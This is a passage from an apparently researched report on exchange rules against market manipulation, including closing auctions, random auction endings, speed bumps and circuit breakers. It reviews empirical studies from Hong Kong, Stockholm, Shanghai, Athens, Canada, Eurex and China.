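Some exchanges show orders or a provisional price while an auction is collecting orders, as is common in the auctions that set closing prices. A spoofer can then place orders to mislead other traders and cancel them just before the auction ends, without risking a trade.

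The Taiwan results from Indriawan and colleagues and from Citadel Securities concern adverse selection and liquidity. Neither group measured spoofing there, so the argument that batching reduces manipulation rests on reasoning about what traders can see.

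## Closing auctions and random ending times

Many exchanges set the last price of the day in a single auction and show traders a provisional price while the auction collects orders. This gives a manipulator a reason to wait until the last second. The evidence on manipulation is more direct here than for the rules in earlier sections, because pushing the closing price produces a visible pattern in which the price jumps just before the close and returns to its earlier level the next morning.

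### Why traders push the closing price

Investment funds value their holdings at closing prices, which also determine the payouts on many derivative contracts. Customers use closing prices to judge their brokers. In *The manipulation of closing prices*, Hillion and Suominen (2004) give the example of a broker that sells a customer's shares at $90 after they closed at $100 the day before. The broker seems to have sold badly if the shares close at $100 again, but if they close at $90, the whole market seems to have fallen. The broker therefore sells more shares at the end of the day to push the price down. In their model, customers know that brokers do this and allow for it, so a broker that stopped would look worse than it is.

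Until 1998, the closing price in Paris was the price of the last trade. In early 1995, more than 2.5% of the day's transactions in the 40 leading shares took place in the last minute, ten times the average minute's share. The spread was also unusually wide then, so an honest trader would have saved money by trading a few minutes earlier.

An auction makes pushing the price more expensive by gathering more traders in one place. In the model, m traders arrive in each period. The exchange stops trading for K periods, and everyone who would have traded then waits for the auction, so (K + 1)m traders take part. The broker's most profitable trade becomes:

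trade with an auction = trade without × (m + 2) / ((K + 1)m + 2)

If ten traders arrive per period and the exchange stops trading for four periods, the broker trades only 23% as many shares. Each share also moves the price only a fifth as far, because five times as many traders absorb it. Together, these effects shrink a distortion of 50 cents to about 2.3 cents.

Hillion and Suominen cite a study by Thomas (1998) that found no abnormal volatility at the close after Paris introduced an auction. But the model assumes that every trader has already told the exchange how much they would buy or sell at each price. Real traders often watch the provisional price and react to it, so when a large order arrives in the last second, there may be few orders waiting at nearby prices.

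### Hong Kong's ten months

Hong Kong introduced a closing auction on 26 May 2008 and withdrew it in March 2009. *Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions* (Suen and Wan, 2010) describes how it worked. Continuous trading stopped at 4:00 p.m. For the next eight minutes, traders could enter, change and cancel orders. For the last two minutes, they could only add market orders, which accept any price. The auction always ended at exactly 4:10.

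The exchange had copied these rules from its opening auction, which had run smoothly for more than six years. They allowed orders priced from a ninth of the 4:00 price to nine times that price, while in continuous trading an order for a HK$50 share had to be within about 2.4% of the market price. The loose limits had done little harm in the morning because derivatives depended less on opening prices than on closing prices.

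On 9 March 2009, the provisional price of HSBC, the exchange's largest company, stayed between HK$37 and HK$38 for almost the whole closing auction. Two seconds before the end, someone entered an order to sell more than 4.7 million shares, and HSBC closed at HK$33. It opened the next morning at HK$37.25. If the whole order traded, the seller received about HK$20 million less than the shares were worth at that opening price, so a manipulator would have needed to gain more than that elsewhere to profit.

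This was a real order that the seller could not cancel, so it was not spoofing, and a minimum resting time would not have prevented it. A message fee would not have prevented it either, since the seller needed only one message.

Suen and Wan looked for the gain from moving the closing price in callable bull and bear contracts, which are bets on a share's price that end early if the price crosses a set level. When a bull contract ends this way, its issuer pays the holder the difference between a fixed strike price and the lowest price the share reaches over a period that usually includes the close. With a strike price of $80 and a lowest price of $82, the issuer owes $2. Pushing the close down to $81 cuts that to $1. Bear contracts work in reverse, so their issuers gain from a higher close.

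The researchers studied 39 large companies from May 2007 to March 2010. They counted a "snipe" when the price or the trading volume changed more in the last five seconds than in any of four other five-second intervals in the final minute. For periods without the auction, the last five seconds were those before the exchange took the closing price. Snipes in volume occurred on 22.2% of stock-days with the auction, compared with 12.5% in the year before it and 15.0% in the year after. But snipes in price were less common with the auction.

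These frequencies are weak evidence of manipulation. If all five intervals were alike, the last would show the largest change up to 20% of the time by chance. The timing and direction of the snipes are stronger evidence. Each contract that ended on a given day raised the chance of a price snipe by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of about 10%. In the last five seconds, the price was six percentage points more likely to fall when a bull contract ended and about four points more likely to rise when a bear contract ended. None of these patterns appeared without the auction.

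Suen and Wan also measured how much of the price change in the last ten minutes had reversed by the next morning's opening.

| Price changes included from each period | Year before the auction | With the auction | Year after the auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 largest | 44% | 87% | 12% |
| 100 largest | 8% | 48% | 11% |
| All | 17% | 24% | 12% |

The difference between the first two periods is clear for the 100 largest changes but not statistically significant for the ten largest, whose figures are uncertain because there are so few of them. Price changes caused by real news about a company should not reverse overnight, so many of the largest moves during the auction period probably had another cause. Manipulation fits best, although an honest investor who needed to sell a large holding at the close could cause the same reversal.

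Without the auction, the exchange recorded the price five times during the last minute and used the median as the closing price. A manipulator had to move at least three of the five prices to be sure of changing the result. Suen and Wan call this method "random closing", although no auction ended at a random time. They conclude that it made closing prices less informative on average than the auction did, because the typical share's daily returns followed the market less closely. The market's movements explained about 64% of the variation in returns with the auction, 57% before it and 49% afterwards. However, the auction period included the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, and shares tend to fall together in a crisis whatever the closing rule.

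### An end that nobody can predict

Hong Kong brought back its closing auction in 2016 with new safeguards, including a price limit and a random ending time. According to the South China Morning Post's *Five things to know about Hong Kong stock market’s new closing auction*, the auction now ends at a random moment between 4:08 and 4:10. Traders can still enter orders during those two minutes but cannot change or cancel them.

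Suppose every moment in the window is equally likely to be the last. The chance that the auction ends too soon after a late order for others to respond is at most:

chance of a surprise = response time needed / length of the window

If the auction ends at a random time in a two-minute window and other traders need two seconds to respond, the chance that it ends before they can respond to a manipulator's order is 2/120, or about 1.7%. A manipulator who waits until late in the window also risks missing the auction. In 2009 the auction ended at a fixed time, so the person who sold HSBC could be certain of leaving other traders only two seconds.

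A random ending time works differently against false orders. *Do volatility extensions improve the quality of closing call auctions?* (Félez-Viñas and Hagströmer, 2021) describes how a manipulator can raise the closing price with a large false sell order. The order attracts buyers who expect a low price. The manipulator cancels it just before the auction ends, and the price jumps because the buyers' orders remain.

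Suppose an auction ends at a random time within a 30-second window, and traders can cancel orders until it ends. If a spoofer plans to cancel a false order halfway through the window, there is a 50% chance that the order will trade first. A spoofer who gains $10 if the trick works but loses $100 if the order trades breaks even when the chance of a loss is one in 11, or about 9%. To avoid an expected loss, that spoofer has to cancel within the first 2.7 seconds, which leaves other traders an average of about 13.6 seconds to correct the price.

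Hong Kong's ban on late cancellations removes the risk of cancelling inside the window but creates a fixed deadline at 4:08. A spoofer can cancel just before then, leaving the buyers it misled unable to withdraw. Other traders can only correct the price by adding new orders before the auction ends. The 2008 auction had the same weakness. On the trading day before the HSBC attack, someone cancelled an order to sell more than 5.8 million HSBC shares one second before the cancellation deadline.

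The redesign seems to have reduced manipulation. Park, Suen and Wan (2022), in *Call auction design and closing price manipulation*, confirm that the original auction was vulnerable, finding that prices reversed more strongly overnight when derivatives expired or large orders arrived just before the close. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reexamining the Impact of Closing Call Auction on Market Quality*, report that an earlier version of that study used difference-in-differences and found that the new design significantly reduced manipulation. *Callable bull/bear contracts, call auction sessions, and price manipulations* reaches the same conclusion by studying how often share prices forced these contracts to end early. But Hong Kong introduced the price limit and the random end together, so the evidence cannot show how much each contributed.

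*Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (Lin, Michayluk and Zou, 2023) tests random endings more directly, using three stock markets that added them to their opening and closing auctions. Sudden price changes at the end of the auction became less likely, volatility fell and prices became more efficient. Order data from one exchange showed that traders changed the timing of their orders, amendments and cancellations. These results give no sign that an actual random ending makes prices less informative, as Hong Kong's median rule may have done.

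### More time after a sudden jump

Since 1 December 2014, Stockholm's exchange has extended its five-minute closing auction by three minutes, but only if the price about to be set is too far from the last price in continuous trading. The limit is usually 5%. This volatility extension is similar to the trading halts that exchanges use during the day, but on a smaller scale. It would have given other traders three minutes to respond to a fall like HSBC's.

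Félez-Viñas and Hagströmer compared Stockholm with Helsinki and Copenhagen, where the same company ran the exchanges under nearly identical rules but did not add extensions at the close. They studied the six months before and after the change and focused on small and medium-sized companies, since the closing auction already worked well for large ones.

In Stockholm, price moves large enough to trigger an extension fell from 27 to 14 among these companies. That is too few for a statistical test, but broader measures also improved:

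- Before the change, returns from one close to the next varied 8.6% more than returns from one morning to the next, which suggests temporary distortions at the close. The excess fell to 2.1%. It also fell in the other two cities, and the researchers attribute 3.7 percentage points of Stockholm's fall to the extension.
- The value of orders that traders cancelled in the last ten seconds fell from 112% of the value traded in the auction to 97%. It did not change in the other cities.
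- The imbalance between buy and sell orders in the last ten seconds fell by about 3% compared with the rest of the auction, a result significant only at the 10% level.

The fall in late cancellations is the best sign that false orders became less common, although honest traders cancel late too. Extensions were so rare that the improvement must have come mostly from the threat of an extension. The auction's share of daily trading shrank in all three cities, but only half as much in Stockholm as in the other two, so the extension does not seem to have driven honest traders away.

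A manipulator can still move the price by 4% without triggering a 5% limit. Stockholm's extension also ends at a fixed time and sets a price no matter how far the price has moved, so someone willing to trigger the extension could move the price again in its last second. Athens closed this gap in 2007 by adding a random delay of up to a minute to the end of its three-minute extensions.

### What Shanghai's auction changed

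Shanghai's stock exchange used to set the closing price by averaging the trades in the last minute. On 20 August 2018, it replaced that average with an auction from 2:57 to 3:00 p.m. Shenzhen, the other main Chinese exchange, had used a closing auction since 2006. Han and colleagues matched 170 Shanghai shares with similar Shenzhen shares and compared the three months before the change with the three months after.

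The closing price became smoother. Before the auction was introduced, it differed from the average price of the preceding 15 minutes by about 0.26%. In the averages Han and colleagues report, this gap shrank by about a tenth relative to Shenzhen. Their regression gives half that effect, but it adjusts for the return from those 15 minutes to the close, which is almost the same as the gap, so the simple comparison is easier to interpret.

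Han and colleagues found no significant improvement in either of their two measures of price efficiency. The auction also had no clear effect on liquidity during continuous trading, as spreads and depth did not change significantly. But it did affect when people traded. The last three minutes' share of daily volume fell from 3.0% to 1.5% in Shanghai and hardly changed in Shenzhen. Han and colleagues suggest that informed traders moved their orders earlier, partly to avoid holding unwanted shares overnight if an order did not trade in the auction.

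They emphasise a shift in trading to the minutes just before the auction, but the share of volume in the preceding 15 minutes rose by only about 0.2 percentage points, while the auction's share fell by 1.4. Most of the lost share must have gone to other parts of the day. Volatility in those 15 minutes rose by about 3%, which was significant only at the 10% level. The increase was about twice as large for smaller companies, whose closing prices also smoothed out more.

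A smoother close suggests less manipulation, but Han and colleagues did not measure manipulation directly. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Can call auction reduce closing price manipulation in the stock market?*, measured it for all companies on the main boards of both exchanges in 2017 and 2018, and concluded that Shanghai's auction reduced it. Manipulation can therefore fall without a measurable gain in price efficiency, perhaps because manipulators distort only a small share of closing prices.

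### Manipulators who move to another moment

Manipulators can also tailor their trades to a new closing rule. In March 1998, Madrid's exchange began to set closing prices at the average price of the last 500 shares traded, so a single trade of 500 shares could determine the closing price if it came last. Hillion and Suominen counted trades of exactly 500 shares in the last 15 seconds of the day. There were 318 in the month before the change and 598 in the month after, although the total number of trades in those seconds fell by 15%.

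Price limits create a similar target because the exchange has to measure them from some earlier price. Before Hong Kong withdrew its first auction, it had planned to keep the closing price within 2% of the price at 4:00 p.m. Suen and Wan predicted that manipulators would then try to move the 4:00 price.

Alexakis, Pappas and Skarmeas (2021), in *Market abuse under different close price determination mechanisms*, looked for this kind of shift in Athens. They knew which investor was behind each trade in the 15 busiest shares. For each share, they picked the five biggest buyers and five biggest sellers over three months, then tested whether prices moved in those investors' favour when they took part in setting the close.

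In November 2005, the Athens stock exchange began setting closing prices by auction instead of averaging the day's last trades. Purchases by large buyers were associated with an extra price rise of 0.56% near the close before the change and 0.19% afterwards. This drop of about two thirds was significant only at the 10% level. Alexakis and colleagues report it as 107% because they calculated a logarithmic change. Sales by large sellers had no clear effect on prices before the change but were associated with an extra fall of about 0.22% afterwards.

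The auction may therefore have reduced manipulation by buyers while making manipulation easier for sellers. But a pension fund that buys a large amount at the close for honest reasons will also raise the price, and Alexakis and colleagues, unlike Suen and Wan, did not check whether prices reversed the next morning.

Alexakis and colleagues also studied the reference price, the last price before the auction begins. When equally many shares could trade at more than one auction price, Athens used the reference price to choose between them. In 2016 and 2017, when one of the large investors made the last trade before the auction, the price rose by an extra 0.09% to 0.12%. They conclude that part of the manipulation had moved to this earlier trade.

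The conclusion is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They did not measure the same effect before Athens had an auction, so they could not observe a shift. They also combined buyers and sellers in this test, who would want to push the reference price in opposite directions.

Until January 2017, the Athens exchange also rejected any auction price more than 3% away from the reference price and used an average of earlier trades instead. When it dropped this rule, the large investors' influence on the close did not change significantly. Most of the price movements in the study were far smaller than 3%, so the limit would rarely have stopped them.

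## Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange puts on incoming orders, usually to prevent latency arbitrage. It applies all day, whereas a closing auction protects only one price a day. A symmetric speed bump delays everyone's messages equally, while an asymmetric one delays only orders that would trade at once against an offer in the book, so traders can still post and cancel offers immediately. Both kinds keep trading continuous, which makes them much easier to introduce than batch auctions.

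### One piece of news under each delay

Suppose bad news makes a market maker's bid of $99 too high. A fast trader's sell order reaches the exchange 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the news, and the market maker's cancellation arrives 50 microseconds later.

| Delay | Sell order takes effect | Cancellation takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 microseconds | 150 microseconds | Fast trader sells at $99 |
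| 350 microseconds on everyone | 450 microseconds | 500 microseconds | Fast trader sells at $99 |
| 350 microseconds on orders that would trade at once | 450 microseconds | 150 microseconds | Market maker escapes |

The symmetric delay does not change who wins the race, but it can still protect some traders if the exchange exempts its own computers. The American exchange IEX delays traders' messages by 350 microseconds, but it immediately updates hidden "pegged" orders, whose prices follow the best prices in the wider market. If the new price reaches IEX after 200 microseconds, IEX can lower a pegged bid 250 microseconds before the fast trader's order takes effect. Hidden orders made up about 80% of IEX's trading in 2017, so Chen, Foley and colleagues question whether its speed bump is symmetric in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017).

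*Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) cites Hu (2019), who found narrower spreads after IEX became a full exchange in 2016. But IEX had been delaying orders since 2013, so Hu's study measures the effect of exchange status more than the effect of the delay.

### Toronto's random delay

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha relaunched on 21 September 2015 with an asymmetric delay that varied randomly between one and three milliseconds. To avoid the delay, a trader had to mark a limit order "post only", which tells the exchange to reject the order if it would trade immediately. The order also had to meet a minimum size, 500 or 700 shares in most stocks, and the trader paid a higher fee.

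This delay can give market makers time to react to an investor's order before all of it has traded. Suppose a pension fund wants 4,000 shares, and Alpha and three other exchanges each offer 1,000 at the best price. The fund's broker sends orders to all four at once. The orders at the other three exchanges trade immediately. A fast market maker on Alpha sees those trades, guesses that someone is buying many shares, and cancels its offer before the delayed order arrives. The fund then has to pay more for its last 1,000 shares.

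If the delay were always two milliseconds, the broker could send Alpha's order two milliseconds early. With the random delay, an order sent that early takes effect up to one millisecond before or after the others. If it is early, the trade on Alpha warns market makers elsewhere, and if it is late, Alpha's offer may be gone.

A small investor who wants 300 shares usually needs only one exchange, so the market maker gets no warning from earlier trades. To attract such orders, Alpha stopped charging traders 0.10 cents a share for taking an offer and began paying them 0.18 cents.

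Chen and colleagues examined trades that used up all the shares available at the best price across the market. Before the relaunch, these trades took about 85% of the shares displayed on Alpha. Afterwards they took 34%, because market makers withdrew the rest in time. Market makers' earnings on Alpha, measured over the 20 seconds after each trade, rose by 1.23 cents a share. Adverse selection fell by 0.69 cents on Alpha and rose by 0.21 to 0.31 cents on the three other exchanges in the study.

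Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX2, an exchange with nearly identical fees and no delay, to separate the effect of the delay from that of the new fees. Market makers earned about the same on both exchanges when Alpha's book contained no exempt orders, but about half a cent a share more on Alpha when it did.

Only market makers fast enough to use the warning benefited. Fast market makers earned 0.49 cents a share more than slow ones on CX2 and 1.61 cents more on Alpha, where slow market makers did worse than on CX2. This is strong evidence that the delay, not the fees, shifted profits to fast market makers. The comparison does not show whether trading in Canada became more expensive overall, because Alpha's relaunch also affected CX2.

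### The dispute over the market-wide cost

The two main studies disagree on that question. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at the Bank of Canada and the Canadian investment industry's regulator, found no harm to the market as a whole and weak evidence of a slight improvement.

| | Chen and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
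| Data | Public data from four exchanges with over 90% of trading | Regulator's records from all Canadian trading venues |
| Stocks | 232 | 240 |
| Period | Ten weeks before and after the relaunch | July to December 2015, leaving out the four weeks around the relaunch |
| Main comparison | The same stocks before the relaunch | Similar American stocks |
| Quoted spread | Rose 0.24 cents, from an average of 3.47 | Not reported |
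| Effective spread | Rose 0.17 cents | Fell about 0.006% of the price, from an average of 0.135% |
| Depth | Rose 17% | No significant change |

Chen and colleagues found wider spreads only in stocks where trades often use up the shares available at the best price, such as expensive stocks with little depth. Quoted spreads in these stocks widened by 0.36 to 0.49 cents more than in other stocks. They conclude that spreads widened by about half a cent, but that figure fits only these stocks. The added depth was partly illusory, since more of the volume had to trade at prices worse than the best displayed price.

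Part of the disagreement could come from the units. An average in cents gives more weight to expensive stocks, where Chen and colleagues found the harm. But in an earlier draft, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2016) measured spreads relative to price and still found that quoted spreads widened, by 0.0066%.

The choice of period probably explains little. Alpha's market share fell from almost 15% to about 4% in the week after the relaunch, and only Chen and colleagues included those disrupted weeks. However, they report similar results for a full year of data.

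The choice of American stocks may matter more. In Anderson and colleagues' averages, effective spreads fell by only 0.0013% of the price in Canada but rose by 0.0062% in the American comparison group, so most of the relative improvement came from worse liquidity in the United States. Chen and colleagues also compared the two countries but found that Canadian spreads widened. They matched different stocks and allowed for a separate trend in each country, because American spreads in their sample were drifting down.

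Alpha's new fees are another complication, since both studies include fees in the effective spread. They made it 0.28 cents a share cheaper to take an offer on Alpha. But Alpha handled only about 8% of trading, so this would lower the market-wide average by about 0.02 cents. The fees could have had larger indirect effects by changing where people traded, although Chen and colleagues found no consistent harm when three other Canadian exchanges had adopted similar fees.

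The studies also disagree about why costs might have risen. Chen and colleagues argue that Alpha drew small investors' orders away from other exchanges, leaving market makers there with more of the risky large ones. Anderson and colleagues used confidential trader codes to identify small investors' orders. On exchanges with ordinary fees, these orders' share of trading rose from 11.3% to 12.6%, which counts against the argument. On CX2, Alpha's closest competitor, their share fell from 17.5% to 11.7%, which suggests that Alpha took such orders mainly from CX2. Market makers on other exchanges could still have suffered because those on Alpha were avoiding large orders.

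Anderson and colleagues point out that investors who used Alpha heavily also cut back on sending orders to several exchanges at once. Such orders fell from 18% to 9% of the orders in their large trades. Chen and colleagues may therefore have mistaken some of the investors' choices for market makers' evasion. But those investors probably cut back because the delay had made sending orders to several exchanges at once unreliable.

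The evidence that profits moved to fast market makers is much stronger than the evidence that overall costs changed. Anderson and colleagues estimate an improvement that would save an investor about C$1.20 on buying and then selling C$20,000 of shares, and the cost in the 2016 draft is about as small.

### Spending on speed

Speed bumps might also discourage firms from spending so much on faster technology. Firms keep this spending secret, so Khapko and Zoican studied it in a laboratory for *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019). They had 56 students at the University of Toronto play 32 rounds of a trading game, mostly in groups of three. In each round, the first player to reach an out-of-date quote won 100 coins, unless a computerised market maker cancelled the quote first.

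Players received 10 or 20 coins per round, which they could keep or spend on speed. If a player spent nothing, their order took five seconds on average, the same as the market maker's cancellation. Spending everything cut the average order time to 2, 1.25 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the group. In most rounds, the researchers added a delay averaging one, three or five seconds. The delay applied either to everyone or only to the players, and its length was fixed or random.

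| Who faced the delay | Share of coins spent on speed, fixed delay | Share spent, random delay |
|---|---|---|
| Players and market maker | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Players only | 60.3% | 58.7% |

Players spent 75.0% without a delay. Only the asymmetric delays had a statistically significant effect, reducing spending by about a fifth. Making a fixed asymmetric delay two seconds longer reduced spending by another five percentage points.

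The rules of the game explain why length matters. For a fixed delay of d seconds on the players alone, a player's chance of winning is:

chance of winning = e^(−d/5) · λ / (Λ + 1/5)

λ is 1 divided by the player's average time in seconds, and Λ is the sum of λ for all the players. The term e^(−d/5) is the chance that the market maker has not cancelled when the delay ends.

Suppose two rivals have cut their average time to 1.25 seconds. Without a delay, matching their speed raises the third player's chance of winning from 10% to 31%, which is worth about 21 coins. A one-second delay reduces that value to 17 coins and a three-second delay to 11. A five-second delay reduces it to less than 8, so full speed is no longer worth buying in rounds where it costs 10 coins. A delay on everyone leaves the value at 21 coins because the market maker has to wait too.

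The game probably understates how much an asymmetric delay could discourage latency arbitrage, because its delays were at most about as long as the market maker's average reaction time. If a real market maker needs 100 microseconds on average to react and the delay is one millisecond, the same formula gives an out-of-date quote only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving the delay. Firms would still need speed on other exchanges. The computerised market maker also had a fixed speed, so the game could not show whether market makers would spend more on speed. On Alpha they had a reason to, because only the fast ones gained.

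### Eurex's delay for options

Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, began a trial of an asymmetric delay on 3 June 2019. It held orders that would trade immediately for one millisecond in options on German shares and three milliseconds in options on French shares. It did not delay orders that would wait in the order book, whoever sent them. An option's value depends closely on the price of the underlying share, so a market maker can use the delay to respond when that price moves.

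Le Moign compared options on French shares at Eurex with those at Euronext, a competing exchange, for two months before and after the trial began. Quoted spreads on Eurex fell by about 1.6 percentage points relative to Euronext. The average spread in a slightly larger sample was 16% of the option's price. Le Moign describes the fall as 15.9%, but the coefficient in the results is −0.0159, which is 1.59 percentage points on the scale Le Moign uses for the other spread coefficients. Trading volume fell by about 5%, and signs of very fast trading became less common.

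Le Moign attributes the narrower spreads to less adverse selection, but price impact, the study's closest measure of adverse selection, did not change significantly. Market makers' earnings per trade did fall significantly, which suggests they were competing harder for business.

Spreads may also have narrowed on Euronext. Spreads on options available on both exchanges fell by 8.5 percentage points on Eurex and 7.2 on Euronext, relative to spreads on options available only on Euronext. Le Moign suggests that traders moving between the exchanges also increased competition on Euronext. But the two groups of options cover different companies, so something else could have affected the spreads. Effective spreads did not change significantly in this comparison.

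Eurex reports larger benefits in options on the DAX, an index of leading German shares. According to its 2021 white paper, spreads were 18% narrower and the quantities on offer more than 30% larger six months after the delay began in August 2020. Eurex has a commercial interest in the result and compared these options only with their own past.

According to the white paper, professional traders seeking brief opportunities were involved in more than 95% of the volume of orders that failed because someone withdrew or changed a quote during the delay. Clients accounted for only 0.1%. If these figures are right, Eurex's delay mostly stopped latency arbitrage, whereas Alpha's often stopped large investors from buying what they saw on offer. The trading firm Optiver warns in *The verdict is in for Eurex’s passive liquidity protection* that a long delay could let market makers choose when to honour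 their quotes. Eurex says it has found no systematic abuse of this kind.

Eurex extended the delay to all options on individual shares in 2020 and to FTSE 100 options in May 2021. Le Moign reports that it covered all equity and index options by February 2022. However, according to FX News Group's *Eurex to activate Passive Liquidity Protection in EURO STOXX 50 Index Options*, Eurex first applied the delay, set at one millisecond, to options on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies, on 10 October 2022. On its website, Eurex describes the delay as active.

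### Who gets the exemption

A speed bump takes no account of why anyone trades, but its exemptions determine who benefits.

| Exchange | What escapes the delay | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| IEX | The exchange's own updates to hidden pegged orders | Traders who let the exchange set their prices |
| TSX Alpha | Large post-only orders, for a higher fee | Market makers who can react within about a millisecond |
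| Chicago Stock Exchange (proposed) | Visible limit orders from approved market makers | Firms that accept a duty to keep quoting |
| Eurex | All orders that would wait in the book | Anyone who posts offers and keeps them up to date |

These choices are contentious. SEC staff approved the Chicago proposal on 18 October 2017, and the commissioners put it on hold eight days later. When two other exchanges proposed delays for gold and silver trading, some traders asked why an exchange should slow some messages and not others, according to FIA MarketVoice (2019), a futures industry publication. Designers of delays for AI agents will also have to decide which actions to exempt.

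None of these studies measured spoofing, but Alpha's exemption could also have helped a spoofer, because it covered large orders that wait in the book. A spoofer could show 5,000 shares for sale on Alpha, watch for purchases on other exchanges, and cancel before a large buyer's delayed order took effect. The spoofer's main risk would be a buyer who sent an order to Alpha alone.

Honest market makers on Alpha also displayed shares that large buyers mostly could not get. Unlike spoofers, they wanted to trade, but only with small investors. In both cases, a regulator looking at the order book would see a large offer disappear. Delaying cancellations as well would make spoofing riskier but remove honest market makers' protection.

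## Trading halts and circuit breakers

A speed bump delays orders all day, but a circuit breaker halts all trading only when the price crosses a threshold. It therefore does not prevent ordinary spoofing. It is meant to interrupt cascades, in which one trader's selling lowers the price and prompts others to sell.

### How a halt starts and ends

American exchanges have one rule for single shares, called limit up-limit down, and another for the whole market. The single-share rule dates from 2013. For most large companies, it forbids trades more than 5% above or below a reference price, roughly the average trade price over the last five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95. If the best offer to sell falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. It collects orders during the pause and restarts trading with an auction,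 which it can postpone if the auction price would be too far from the earlier price.

Because the reference price keeps moving, the speed of a fall matters more than its size. During a steady fall, the five-minute average is close to the price two and a half minutes ago, so:

gap below the average ≈ 2.5 × fall per minute

A share has to fall by about 2% a minute to reach the 5% limit. One that falls by 1% a minute for half an hour loses about 26% of its value without triggering a pause.

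The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close, so slow falls count too. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two thresholds do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. China introduced a similar rule with lower thresholds in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

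### Why traders might race to sell

The main objection to circuit breakers is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to trade before it, pushing the price to the threshold. Suppose an investor needs to sell today. Selling in a hurry costs an extra 20 cents a share, but failing to sell before the market closes would cost $1 a share. The investor should sell at once if the chance of an early closure is above 20%.

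If prices move at random, that chance is:

chance of closure = 2 · [1 − Φ(d / s)]

Here d is the distance to the threshold, s is the typical price movement over the rest of the day, and Φ is the normal probability used earlier for a market maker's resting order. If s is 2%, the chance of reaching the threshold passes 20% when the price is about 2.6 percentage points away. Investors who were willing to wait then start selling, which lowers the price and makes waiting riskier for everyone else.

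A wider gap between thresholds makes an immediate second halt much less likely. China's second threshold was two points below its first, which gives a 32% chance that the market closes as soon as trading resumes. The American thresholds of 7% and 13% are six points apart, which gives a 0.3% chance of an immediate second halt, and that halt lasts only another 15 minutes.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) find that the effect has the same direction in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, using a full model of a stock market. Optimistic investors in the model borrow to buy more shares. Because they could not sell during a closure, they reduce their holdings when one becomes likely. The circuit breaker lowers the share price, makes it more volatile and raises the chance that it will reach the threshold.

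Laboratory evidence suggests that the length of the stop matters. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001), in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, ran nine small markets with a temporary halt, a closure or no interruption. Participants brought their trades forward when they faced a closure, but neither kind of circuit breaker changed how far prices strayed from the asset's true value.

*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied Taiwan's stock exchange when a share's price could not move more than 7% in a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one. The weaker result is more relevant to circuit breakers, which are mainly meant to prevent panic selling. A daily price limit also differs from a halt because trading can continue at the limit.

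### China's four days

China's rule lasted four trading days. On the first, 4 January 2016, the CSI 300 reached the 5% threshold shortly after 1 p.m. When trading resumed 15 minutes later, the index took about six minutes to reach 7%, and the market closed for the day. On 7 January, it reached the first threshold 12 minutes after the market opened and the second about two minutes after trading resumed, so investors could trade for less than 15 minutes that day.

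The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the rule was not the main cause of the falls but had produced a magnet effect and done more harm than good.

The timing supports the regulator's view. On 7 January, the index lost its first five points at an average of about 0.4 points a minute, and the last two at about one point a minute. But investors also had other reasons to sell. The currency was falling, and a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. After the regulator suspended the rule, Shanghai's main index still lost more than 5% on 11 January and more than 6% on 26 January. The circuit breaker probably made the falls faster, but two days of trading are too few to tell how much smaller the falls would have been without it.

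The American thresholds had a better test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed each time, and the index never fell as far as the 13% threshold, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and because the halts applied to every share, there was no similar market without a halt for comparison.

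### What happens after a single share stops

Researchers have a better comparison when an exchange halts trading in one stock while others keep trading. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compared halts with "pseudohalts", periods without a halt matched for length, time of day and size of price change. On the first full trading day after a real halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher.

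These figures probably exaggerate the harm. Exchange officials chose when to halt trading, often because of important company news that would have made the share more volatile anyway. Matching shares by their price changes cannot fully correct for this.

Modern halts are automatic, so officials no longer choose when to impose them, but their effect is still hard to isolate because halted shares are already moving sharply. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) uses Nasdaq order data and difference-in-differences to study the pauses that American exchanges introduced after the flash crash of 2010. The first version paused a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price. But volatility rose afterwards, and the pauses made liquidity worse by widening spreads.

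A pause can help correct a price even if trading remains turbulent. The possibility of a pause may also prevent some extreme trades. Hautsch and Horvath found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. Comparing prices before and after each pause would not reveal this effect.

The newer price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening. The SEC staff's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* reports 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, most of them exchange-traded funds. When the assets in a fund stop trading, market makers can't value the fund accurately or hedge by trading those assets, so halting one security can reduce liquidity in another. The exchanges later changed their reopening auctions to make extreme prices less likely.

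### Causing a halt on purpose

False orders alone cannot easily trigger a trading pause in the US. For a share with a reference price of $100, someone has to leave an offer to sell at $95 for 15 seconds, and anyone can buy at that price. A spoofer who cancels early ends the countdown unless other sellers are also offering at $95.

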